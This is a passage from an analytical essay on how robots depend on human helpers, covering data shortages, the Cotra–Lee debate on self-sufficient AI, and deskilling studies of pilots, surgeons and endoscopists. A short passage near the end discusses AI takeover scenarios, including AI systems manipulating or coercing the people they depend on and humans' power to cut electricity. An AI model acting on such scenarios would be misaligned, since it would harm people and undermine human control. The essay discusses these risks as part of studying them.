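The recordings are also worth money. Hindustan Times describes Asimov, a San Francisco start-up that runs a cleaning company to gather training data for robots. A cleaner covered in sensors works the first three hours for free, and later visits start at $10 an hour because a home that Asimov has already recorded is less valuable. Someone who buys a home robot may be giving away similar recordings.

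A company could protect its customers' privacy by deleting the video after every session. May Mobility says it does not keep the raw data it streams to its remote staff. But a robot maker that deletes everything loses data it could use to train the robot to manage without help.

### Why the last human step matters

The economist Michael Kremer published a model in 1993 that helps explain what a remaining human step does to a largely automated process. He called it the O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Making a product takes several tasks, and a mistake in any one of them can ruin the whole product, however well people did the rest. In simplified form:

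output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the value of a perfect product. Each *q*, a number between 0 and 1, is the quality of one task, meaning the average share of the product's value that remains after that task. Because the qualities multiply, the product's overall quality can't be higher than that of its worst task.

Suppose packing an order takes ten steps. Robots do nine at 99.9% quality each, and a person does the tenth at 95%. The whole process then reaches about 94.1%. Perfect robots would raise this only to 95%, but improving the person's step to 99% would raise it to 98.1%. So once the robots are good, a company gains more from training its helpers than from buying better robots.

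Careful human work also becomes more valuable as the robots improve. If the nine robot steps together preserved 60% of an order's value, the same improvement in the person's work would add 2.4 percentage points instead of 4. This fits Waymo's practice of reserving its most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a team of its most experienced agents.

The human step can also limit speed. If an order takes ten minutes and two of those are human work, it would still take two minutes even if the robots worked instantly, which is at most a fivefold speedup. To handle more orders at once, the firm would have to hire more people.

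The problem is smaller than the model predicts when mistakes are easy to undo. A worker can refold one bad towel without touching the rest of the load, so a bad fold doesn't make the other towels less valuable. The O-ring argument applies best to work such as wiring a battery pack, where one bad connection may make all the others useless.

### Do interventions reduce themselves?

Robot companies reply, with good reason, that every intervention shows the robot how to avoid needing the next one. A recording of an intervention shows the correct action after the robot's own mistake, which is the kind of example that the training method DAgger collects. Ultra says its interventions continuously generate data that improves the next version of the model.

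Weave's results support the reply. After Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the initial training of its model, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. By the staffing rule, half as many interventions would let each helper cover twice as many robots. In practice the gain may be smaller, because the easy problems probably disappear first and the remaining ones take longer to fix. The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from the interventions and how much from Weave's other recordings.

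Motional also turns the plans its staff review into training data. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. Motional attributes the fall to better software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages don't show how much the total number of remote interactions changed. The total fell by almost nine-tenths if the cars needed other kinds of help as often as before, but it didn't fall at all if they needed those kinds of help about nine times as often.

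As failures become rarer, each robot also provides fewer examples to learn from. For a robot doing 60 tasks an hour around the clock, cutting the failure rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces failures from 72 a day to fewer than two. A large fleet can make up for this. Hindustan Times quotes a Californian robotics executive's estimate that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates videos. A maker with a few dozen machines would wait much longer to see the same rare problem twice, and its helpers would get little practice at solving it.

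Moravec described how engineers in the 1990s fixed a robot's most frequent failure, which revealed a rarer one, and then fixed that. This process, which works best where the surroundings stay the same, made the best mobile robots of the time very reliable on their prearranged routes.

Waymo has taken its cars to new places instead. It says it has materially reduced the number of requests per mile and expects this to continue. Yet as it expands to 15 American cities, its cars keep encountering situations they have no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Both can be true because the total number of requests also depends on how far the fleet drives. If requests per mile fell by half while the fleet drove three times as far, staff would receive 50% more requests.

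A laundry that folds the same towels every day can expect to need less human help each year, as long as its supplier trains the robot on past cases where a person had to step in. The supplier may still need as many helpers as before, because it keeps selling robots to customers with different towels.

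## How long the period could last

Dependable general-purpose robots could be five years away or fifty, and well-informed people disagree by about that much. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated a related question about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to keep maintaining and copying themselves even if a plague killed everybody.

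In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In January, Cotra (2026) had written in *Self-sufficient AI* that it might even happen within five years.

### A later milestone than a useful robot

Self-sufficient AI would need robots that can mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, repair power stations and build their own replacements. This is far more than a robot needs to do most of the housework, and people can build and repair a housekeeping robot. Useful general-purpose robots should therefore arrive before self-sufficient AI, possibly decades before.

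Cotra's forecast implies that the period will be short if AI becomes self-sufficient through robots. She expects the harder physical work to require general-purpose robots, and companies would need several years to build millions of them and install them in mines and plants. To finish by 2036, they would need capable robots by the early 2030s. But she also allows for another route, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The more her forecast relies on this route, the less it implies about when general-purpose robots will arrive.

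Lee's fifty years includes the 10 to 20 years he thinks it would take to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired copies. Counting back from 2076 puts that prototype at roughly 2056 to 2066, but a robot can be useful long before it matches a person. Lee says cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Somebody could accept his median and still expect a good household robot by 2040.

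Cotra and Lee disagree more about robot hardware than about software. Cotra recalls Lee saying online that AI might well have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. She thinks humanoids aren't useful yet mainly because their software is weak, so better models would make the existing machines useful. Lee thinks the machines themselves fall well short of a human body.

### The shortage of robot data

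Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot training dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a robot with as much training as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

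He meant this as an illustration, because the rate of collection is rising. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth of data in about 17 years. If it tripled every year, it would take between 10 and 11 years.

The start-up Generalist AI has already collected well over one year of recordings. Its paper *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company claimed half a million hours, or about 57 years, for its next model, but conceded that the model "does not solve all tasks". Figure's contributors add some 50,000 hours of video a day. At that rate, they would reach 100,000 years of footage in about 48 years. However, Goldberg counts only video paired with a robot's motor commands, which footage of people doing chores lacks.

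Nobody knows how much data would be enough. City News Service says that a basic general-purpose model typically needs tens of millions of hours from real machines, and that only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years, roughly a thirtieth of Goldberg's figure. Generalist claims to have at least 500,000 hours by itself, so the two sources must be counting different things.

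Robots may also learn to use data more efficiently. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail. The robot needed 50 hours of training when it learned by trial and error with extra rewards for partial progress. When researchers gave it 25 human demonstrations first, it needed about six hours and learned a better technique.

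Simulation offers almost unlimited practice, but mostly for the easier skills. The Allen Institute for AI trained a model in 94,200 simulated environments, and a real robot using that model could then put an apple on a plate. The researchers did not attempt cloth, rope or tight-fitting parts.

Goldberg's own remedy is to put specialised robots to work and record what they do. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data, with people helping when the machines dropped packages a few times an hour. Better data should produce better robots, which can take on similar jobs and collect more data. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out that very few AI-controlled robots do real work so far, and that the data they record is extremely repetitive. If Goldberg's plan works, data collected during the specialised period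 will train the robots that bring it to an end. A million robots sorting similar parcels would contribute less to that training than a smaller number working in many different trades.

### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several families of factory and warehouse robots, thinks much of the data is the wrong kind. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he describes a Swedish laboratory demonstration in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip.

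Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them in a useful form. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, and film of people's hands doesn't capture it. In September 2025 he concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

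Brooks's readers raised good objections. One pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity differs greatly from what factory work or nursing demands. Another suggested that robots could make up for missing touch with infrared, ultrasound and other sensors, as driverless cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Brooks said he did not object to that and was criticising the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone.

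In the match test, touch made the task faster and easier, but the woman still lit the match without feeling in her fingertips. Brooks cited Benjie Holson's household challenges as evidence of how little robots could do, but Physical Intelligence soon demonstrated most of them, and its π0.7 model folds laundry without a sense of touch. These results are evidence against the claim that robots can't learn such tasks from vision at all, but not against his forecast about profit, because the robot failed almost half of its attempts at the challenges.

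Holson published a harder list in January 2026, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any task on the list. The list also includes making a bed, which Figure's September results suggest robots can now do some of the time.

Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but that none of these sensors stand up to heavy use. Cotra asks whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls with mass production, but if they couldn't, adding factory capacity wouldn't help.

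### Machines that wear out

Lee points out that a robot will not pay for itself if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor. Humanoids still have trouble working for an hour. According to a robotics analyst quoted by Understanding AI, Unitree's G1 could once carry a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60 minutes. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes with a 10-minute rest. The share of time it can work has risen from about a tenth to between a third and three-fifths.

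Some faults appear only after long use. At Agility Robotics, a few humanoids that had been in the field for a while began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps, until crouching pulled a cable loose. Standing up pushed the cable back in, so the robot then seemed fine. Smarter software could perhaps have diagnosed the fault sooner, but only after somebody had run robots for long enough to produce it.

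The best reply is that prices are falling, so buyers can replace robots more often. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. At that price, a robot that lasts 20,000 working hours costs $1.15 an hour. One that lasts 2,000 hours costs $11.50 an hour, and one that lasts 200 costs $115. Making a robot last ten times as long saves as much per hour as cutting its price by 90%. Repairs complicate this calculation, but a robot that breaks down constantly also needs a mechanic nearby.

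### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. AI systems without it would face the same delay.

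Cotra replies that chip makers can't keep up with the demand from AI companies, so somebody will profit from training AI systems to do what the Taiwanese experts do. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work. The people who remain are there to fix machines when something goes wrong, and their knowledge is the hardest to pass on.

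Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that the profit motive is weaker for the thousands of obscure components that a chip factory also needs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make those components. Her forecast therefore depends on robots learning new jobs cheaply, which they can't yet do reliably.

Tacit knowledge should delay self-sufficient AI much more than useful robots, since a household robot doesn't have to know how to run a chip factory. But every workplace has some local knowledge. The Chinese bearing factory that uses Kuavo humanoids found that the robots could succeed more than 95% of the time in the laboratory. To stay above 98% on the factory floor, they needed data from the production line, with its oil stains and changing light.

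### Slow scaling and failed predictions

Six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University to see sidewalk robots made by Starship, which are boxes on wheels that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a good deal since, but its robots are still uncommon, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee guesses that repairs and human help kept profit margins low.

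Driverless cars disappointed more people. In 2015, the head of Google's self-driving project said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In 2016, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. A decade later, according to Understanding AI, Waymo operates in 11 cities and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Moravec's prediction of the first universal robots by 2010 was also too early.

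These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember predictions that failed badly, and most of the examples came from companies with something to sell. Robots have also improved faster than expected. At the World Humanoid Robot Games, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026, which is faster than any person has run. But running is much easier for a robot than handling objects.

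Changing definitions make forecasts harder to grade. Brooks published a set of dated predictions in 2018 and has been scoring them since. He notes that "self-driving car" then meant a car that needed no further human input, but now includes cars with remote helpers. He expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change in the same way. He thinks that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but many will have wheels, three arms or suction cups, and each kind will do a specialised job. A forecast that humanoids will be everywhere by 2040 could therefore come true while robots still work well only at specialised tasks.

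Cotra doubts that adoption will be slow in the AI industry. She argues that AI companies and chip makers are eager to automate and face few consumer regulations, so they should need no more than a couple of years to adopt the technology once it works. Her argument is plausible for chip factories but applies less well to home robots, which have to satisfy safety regulators and millions of customers.

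Roboticists as a group seem closer to Lee. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports on a conference debate in China about whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80% of some 3,000 attendees voted no. Most had made up their minds before the debate began, though the arguments increased the majority. Goldberg, who was on the winning side, told Nautilus that humanoids still can't tie a shoe or chop vegetables. The vote recorded the opinions of people who chose to attend. Replacing most workers is also a very demanding outcome, so somebody who expected good household robots in 2035 could still have voted no.

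### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, explains how the slow growth of robotics could become very fast. In the first stage, workers wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems use the recordings to advise each worker in real time. Forethought estimates that this could roughly double each worker's output and, through better organisation, triple each firm's, while office workers moving to manual jobs could double the workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output about twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to ten.

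In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, but Forethought thinks robots that build more robots could double their number in about one year. One of its estimates is based on American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half of its physical capital. Factories that made only more factories would therefore double in about two years. Better management by AI and work around the clock could shorten this to a year or less. In the last stage, microscopic machines might double in days or weeks.

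Growth should also accelerate, because robots become easier to make as factories gain experience. If the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years, compared with 54 years at the recent pace. Nine doublings would multiply the number of robots by 512.

All of this begins only once robots can do nearly every physical job involved in making robots. Forethought's account is therefore an argument against Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years between a prototype and a billion copies, but it gives no reason to expect the prototype sooner. It also includes a long period in which people still do the physical work, directed by AI.

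Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot could be assembling others of its kind in less than two years. He reasons that once a robot can reliably perform individual dexterous acts, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. Whether robots can master those individual acts in that time is disputed. In February 2026, Epoch AI's researchers still placed furniture assembly in the earliest of their five categories.

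Assembling a robot from supplied parts is also a much smaller achievement than Forethought's loop, in which machines make the motors, batteries and chips too. A row of robot arms could put together humanoids in a fixed order while people delivered the parts. The arms would be very useful specialised robots, but their success would not show that any robot could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Extrapolating the shipments

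Cotra asked Lee whether a steady trend in robot production, like those for solar panels and batteries, would be a good basis for forecasts. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts to grow, but said repairability does not follow such a curve.

City News Service says that China's humanoid shipments should rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, which is growth by a factor of 3.47. It doesn't name a source for either number. If shipments multiply by *g* every year after 2026, the number of years until they reach 100 million a year is:

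years = log(100,000,000 ÷ 62,500) ÷ log(*g*)

| Yearly growth in shipments | Years until 100 million a year | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 times (2025 to 2026) | 5.9 | 2032 |
| Doubling | 10.6 | 2037 |
| 50% | 18.2 | 2044 |
| 9% (the growth of the factory robot stock in 2025) | 86 | 2112 |

The starting number has little effect on the dates. In the first half of 2026, only about 18% of humanoids went into manufacturing and logistics. Counting only that share of the 62,500, or about 11,000 robots, makes the first date less than a year and a half later and the second two and a half years later.

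The growth rate matters far more, and it depends on whether the robots become useful. Most current buyers want humanoids for shows, research or collecting data, and these markets will be saturated long before sales reach 100 million a year. At Unitree's average price in 2025, 100 million robots a year would cost about $2.3 trillion. Prices would fall at such volumes, but buyers would still spend sums of that order only on robots that did enough useful work to justify the price. The table therefore shows how quickly factories could supply useful robots if growth continued, but not when robots will become useful.

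Investors seem to have noticed the difference. City News Service reports that investment in complete humanoid robots has fallen noticeably this year, while more money has gone into hands, touch sensors and AI models.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Lee would move towards earlier dates if the number of humanoids rose quickly while their cost and repair needs fell. Cotra would move towards later ones if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if robots didn't take over more chip and power production. Lee adds that rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people were keeping an essential role. He expects this outcome, in which specialised robots do 95% to 99% of a job and a person carries parts, unloads trucks and makes repairs.

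### How many people AI systems still need

The last few per cent of the work also affects who has power over AI. An AI system that can't replace people needs them to keep its chips supplied with electricity. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that such an AI remains vulnerable because people could cut off its electricity and live without it themselves. Cotra similarly argues that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

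This gives people a check on AI, but shutting down the grid would also hurt them, because it powers hospitals, water pumps and food storage as well as data centres. The check works only if enough of the necessary workers refuse together and nobody can replace them.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole process of producing and running AI, count the people it requires and track the number over time. She guesses that it requires tens of millions today. If the number is 30 million, automating 99% of their work would leave 300,000 people, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. A larger AI industry would need more people at any given level of automation. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. If a Chilean mine supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do what the robots can't.

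The workers' skills matter as well as their number. Lee thinks an AI could run a society a decade or more before robots can replace people, by telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do. A chip engineer who goes on strike is hard to replace today. If an AI could talk an untrained person through the job, almost anybody willing to follow instructions could replace the engineer. The check could therefore weaken while AI systems still depended on millions of people.

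Cotra also warns that AI systems might take control of the world while they still needed human labour, by manipulating or coercing the people they relied on. As long as they need tens of millions of people, many of those people would have to cooperate. Cotra says a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern once a few thousand are enough.

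## What it means to depend on robots

People can easily overlook how much they need a machine that works every day. The need becomes obvious when the machine stops. Dependence, the loss that the fallback can't make up, is the product of two quantities for an outage of length *t*:

dependence(*t*) = loss(*t*) × unrestored share(*t*)

Here the loss is everything people would go without if nothing took over the robot's work, and the unrestored share is the fraction of that loss that remains despite the fallback. If a laundry's folding robot stops for a day, 1,000 towels may go unfolded. If the staff can fold 900 by hand, the unrestored share is 10% and the laundry's dependence for a one-day outage is 100 towels.

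The length of the outage matters because a short one may end before the fallback has started, while a long one gives people time to hire and train replacements.

### Two towns with delivery robots

Two invented towns, Alder and Birch, each eat 100 tonnes of food a day. In Alder, robots deliver 90 tonnes, but the town keeps van drivers on call. The drivers can start six hours after the robots stop and carry 80 tonnes a day. In Birch, robots deliver 30 tonnes, but the town has no drivers left. The other 70 tonnes arrive on a railway with no spare capacity. Either town would need 60 days to find vans and train enough new drivers to replace its robots completely.

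| Outage | Alder: unrestored share | Alder: food missing | Birch: unrestored share | Birch: food missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 3.75 tonnes | 100% | 1.25 tonnes |
| 1 day | 33% | 30 tonnes | 100% | 30 tonnes |
| 1 week | 14% | 90 tonnes | 100% | 210 tonnes |
| 30 days | 12% | 320 tonnes | 100% | 900 tonnes |
| 1 year | 2% | 620 tonnes | 16% | 1,800 tonnes |

Alder misses more food in the first hour, but this hardly matters because people have food at home. After a day, both towns have missed the same amount. From then on Birch is worse off, even though its robots deliver a third as much food as Alder's, and after a month it has missed nearly three times as much as Alder.

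The tonnages probably understate the difference. If Birch's robots serve the same 30% of households every day, those households get nothing for two months unless their neighbours share. Alder could spread its shortage of 10 tonnes a day so that everyone eats about a tenth less.

However, Alder keeps its advantage only while its drivers remain available. Suppose half of them have moved away or let their licences lapse, and nobody has checked. The others can carry 40 tonnes a day, so Alder would lose 1,510 tonnes of deliveries in a 30-day outage, far more than Birch would. The town could find this out with little disruption by switching off its robots for a day and measuring how much arrives.

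### Use, trust and suppliers

Frequent use is a poor guide to dependence. Alder uses robots for nearly everything but could manage without them for a month. Trust also differs from dependence, because it is a belief about how well the robot works. A nurse may trust a self-driving linen cart far too much, even though a porter could take over its work within ten minutes. A manager who thinks the carts are dreadful still depends on them if the porters have gone. Excessive trust causes harm while the robot is running, when people stop checking its work.

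A business can also be tied to one supplier without depending much on its robots. A bakery that can get spare parts from only one company will probably pay too much for them, but it can keep baking if its staff still know how to load the ovens. A warehouse with robots from three makers can drop any one maker, but it still depends on robots if none of its staff can do the picking.

Dependence on a supplier matters more when the robot can't run without that supplier. Embodied, a Californian start-up, sold a talking robot for children called Moxie for about $800. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing for lack of money. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so even robots with no mechanical faults were going to stop talking. The company later released software that let owners run a server themselves, which helped families who could set one up. Buying another robot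 would not have fully made up for the loss, because a child who is fond of Moxie may not want a different one.

An owner who has only one robot can also depend on it heavily. Suppose a farm has one milking robot for 60 cows and milks each cow twice a day. A fault that lasts an hour makes no difference, but after a day without milking, the cows are in pain and at risk of udder infections. A farmer who has kept the old milking machines can use them again that evening, but one who has sold them has to milk by hand, which takes 14 hours a day at seven minutes a cow. The second farmer's dependence is therefore mostly a question of how soon a mechanic can come.

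### Bainbridge's argument

In these examples the fallback is already there or already gone when the robot stops. The more worrying possibility is that using robots wears the fallback away. The classic statement of this argument is by Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Applied to robots, it has four premises:

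1. Robots take over the routine part of a job.
2. The people who did that work leave, or they stay and lose practice.
3. Exceptions remain, and they are harder than the routine work was.
4. The robot cannot handle them.

It follows that failures fall on people who are less able to cope than their predecessors were.

The first premise describes how engineers normally work. They automate what they can specify and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls an arbitrary collection. Amazon's Vulcan robot fits this pattern, since its software leaves people the picks it cannot plan. Robots have quickly taken over much of the routine in surgery. According to UC Santa Barbara, American surgeons did more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012. UroToday's *Is open surgery training necessary in the era of robotics* (2024) reports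 that surgeons use robots for over 90% of radical prostatectomies, operations to remove the prostate.

The fourth premise is true of specialised robots almost by definition, because a robot that could handle the exceptions would not be brittle. If general-purpose models learn to handle those exceptions, the argument no longer applies.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a task can be hard for a robot and easy for a person. If a robot fails by knocking a towel behind the table, almost anyone can retrieve the towel. Many robot failures are like this, and they create a need for people but not for skill. In Birch, for example, residents still know how to drive, but there are no vans and nobody whose job is to make deliveries.

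The premise is much more plausible when the exception is an emergency. Bainbridge points out that an operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the situation calls for more skill than average. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who answers an alarm has to act before there is time to get that feel.

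Rare exceptions also give people little practice. Suppose four surgeons share 200 operations a year equally and do them all by hand. If they switch to a robot and still have to finish 1% of operations by hand, each surgeon goes from working by hand in 50 operations a year to an average of one every two years.

Three studies test whether people lose skill. Only the study of surgeons involves robots, and the surgeons steer those robots themselves. The studies of pilots and endoscopists involve other kinds of automation, so they show what may happen to people who work alongside autonomous robots but do not measure it.

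### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a good group to study because autopilots and flight computers do so much of their routine work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and roughly every two minutes the researchers asked them whether they were thinking about the flight.

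The pilots could still handle the aircraft. Only two said they ever practised with the main automatic systems off, but the pilots as a group made few serious errors. On the approach to the airport area, for example, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet when they flew by hand and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

The pilots did much worse at working out where they were and what to do next. None ever practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

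Casner and colleagues also secretly turned off the warning system and introduced instrument faults. When all the airspeed readings went wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning sounded, which meant the wings were close to losing lift. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

The pilots were tested on one day, so the result can't show how well they navigated before they had flight computers. Navigation might be harder than holding an altitude. But the result agrees with a 1971 experiment, which the researchers cite, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated. The one-day simulator test was harsher than real life in one respect, because the co-pilot was told not to offer advice.

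If workers beside robots follow the same pattern, someone who used to fold towels will still be able to after five years, but someone who used to find faults on a production line may not. A company that checks its fallback by asking people to repeat the simple movements would then get a misleadingly good result.

### Surgeons who train beside a robot

A surgical robot such as the da Vinci copies the movements of a surgeon sitting at a console. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at UC Santa Barbara, examined how trainees learn to use one. Over two years at five hospitals, he compared robotic surgery with open surgery, the older method in which the surgeon cuts the patient open and works by hand. He also interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other hospitals.

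The usual apprenticeship worked well in open surgery, where trainees take on more of the operation as they improve. It failed in robotic surgery, where the robot greatly limited the trainees' part in the work, and only a minority became competent. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane as saying that these trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

*Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (Beane, 2022) describes how that minority managed it. Some concentrated on robots from early in their training and neglected everything else. Others spent their spare time on simulators and videos, and one of them watched the same hour-long recording about 200 times. The rest found operations at the edge of their ability that they could do with little supervision, often against hospital policy.

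Trainees who specialise in robotic surgery early are a particular concern, because surgeons sometimes have to remove the robot quickly and finish by hand. According to Beane, they almost never do this because the robot has broken down, and more often because somebody has nicked a vein or cut into a tumour. His evidence strongly suggests that trainees who concentrated on robots too soon will not be ready to take over by hand. He based this on 94 operations he observed and on what people told him, but he didn't measure how patients fared when those trainees had to operate by hand.

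Unlike the pilots, who had learned a skill and stopped using it, many of these trainees may never learn open surgery. American urologists must perform a minimum number of certain operations to qualify. Merrill, Sohl and colleagues note in *The Balance between Open and Robotic Training among Graduating Urology Residents* that the requirement sets no minimum for each technique, so a trainee could meet it with very few open operations. A urologist predicts in AUANews' *Open radical prostatectomy is no longer relevant in urologic residency* that within a few years no surgeons will still do open prostatectomies.

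Losing a technique still matters if a few patients need it, even though the robotic operation may be better for nearly everyone. The chair of the debate that UroToday covered described a 25-year-old with testicular cancer whose surgeons had to replace his aorta and vena cava, the largest blood vessels in the body, because of where the tumour was. A hospital needs somebody who can do such an operation even if it comes up only once in several years.

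### Endoscopists on days without AI

In late 2021, four Polish clinics started using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others, which came close to a planned withdrawal. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

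The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so doctors found one in about a fifth fewer patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

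But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who sees several reasons to doubt that AI alone caused the decline.

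The results on days with the software add to that doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they found before the clinics had any AI. If the software helps and only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the aided rate should have been above 28.4%. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. The shortfall on aided days might also be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

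Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years in medicine to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they made decisions without the software. If so, their habits changed more than their skills did, and the change might reverse within weeks if they stopped using AI. It would also mean that people can become a weaker fallback long before they forget how to do the job.

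### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Many plans for robots give a person the task of watching for trouble. Bainbridge thought this was close to impossible. Laboratory studies had shown that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

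A more reliable robot makes the watcher's job harder. If a robot fails once in 200 hours, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year sees ten failures. If it becomes ten times as reliable, the watcher sees one failure a year and can reasonably expect none on any given afternoon.

The usual answer is an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also warns that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A robot that retries its failed grasps could do the same. As a finger wears out, the robot might need two attempts for each item, then four, while the orders still leave on time. Unless the robot reported its retries, the supervisor wouldn't learn about the wear until the finger broke.

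The pilots' results partly support her. Their minds wandered from the flight about 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more later made more navigation errors without the computer, and this difference accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. The study had only 16 pilots, and it can't establish that mind-wandering caused the errors, since less capable pilots may also be less attentive.

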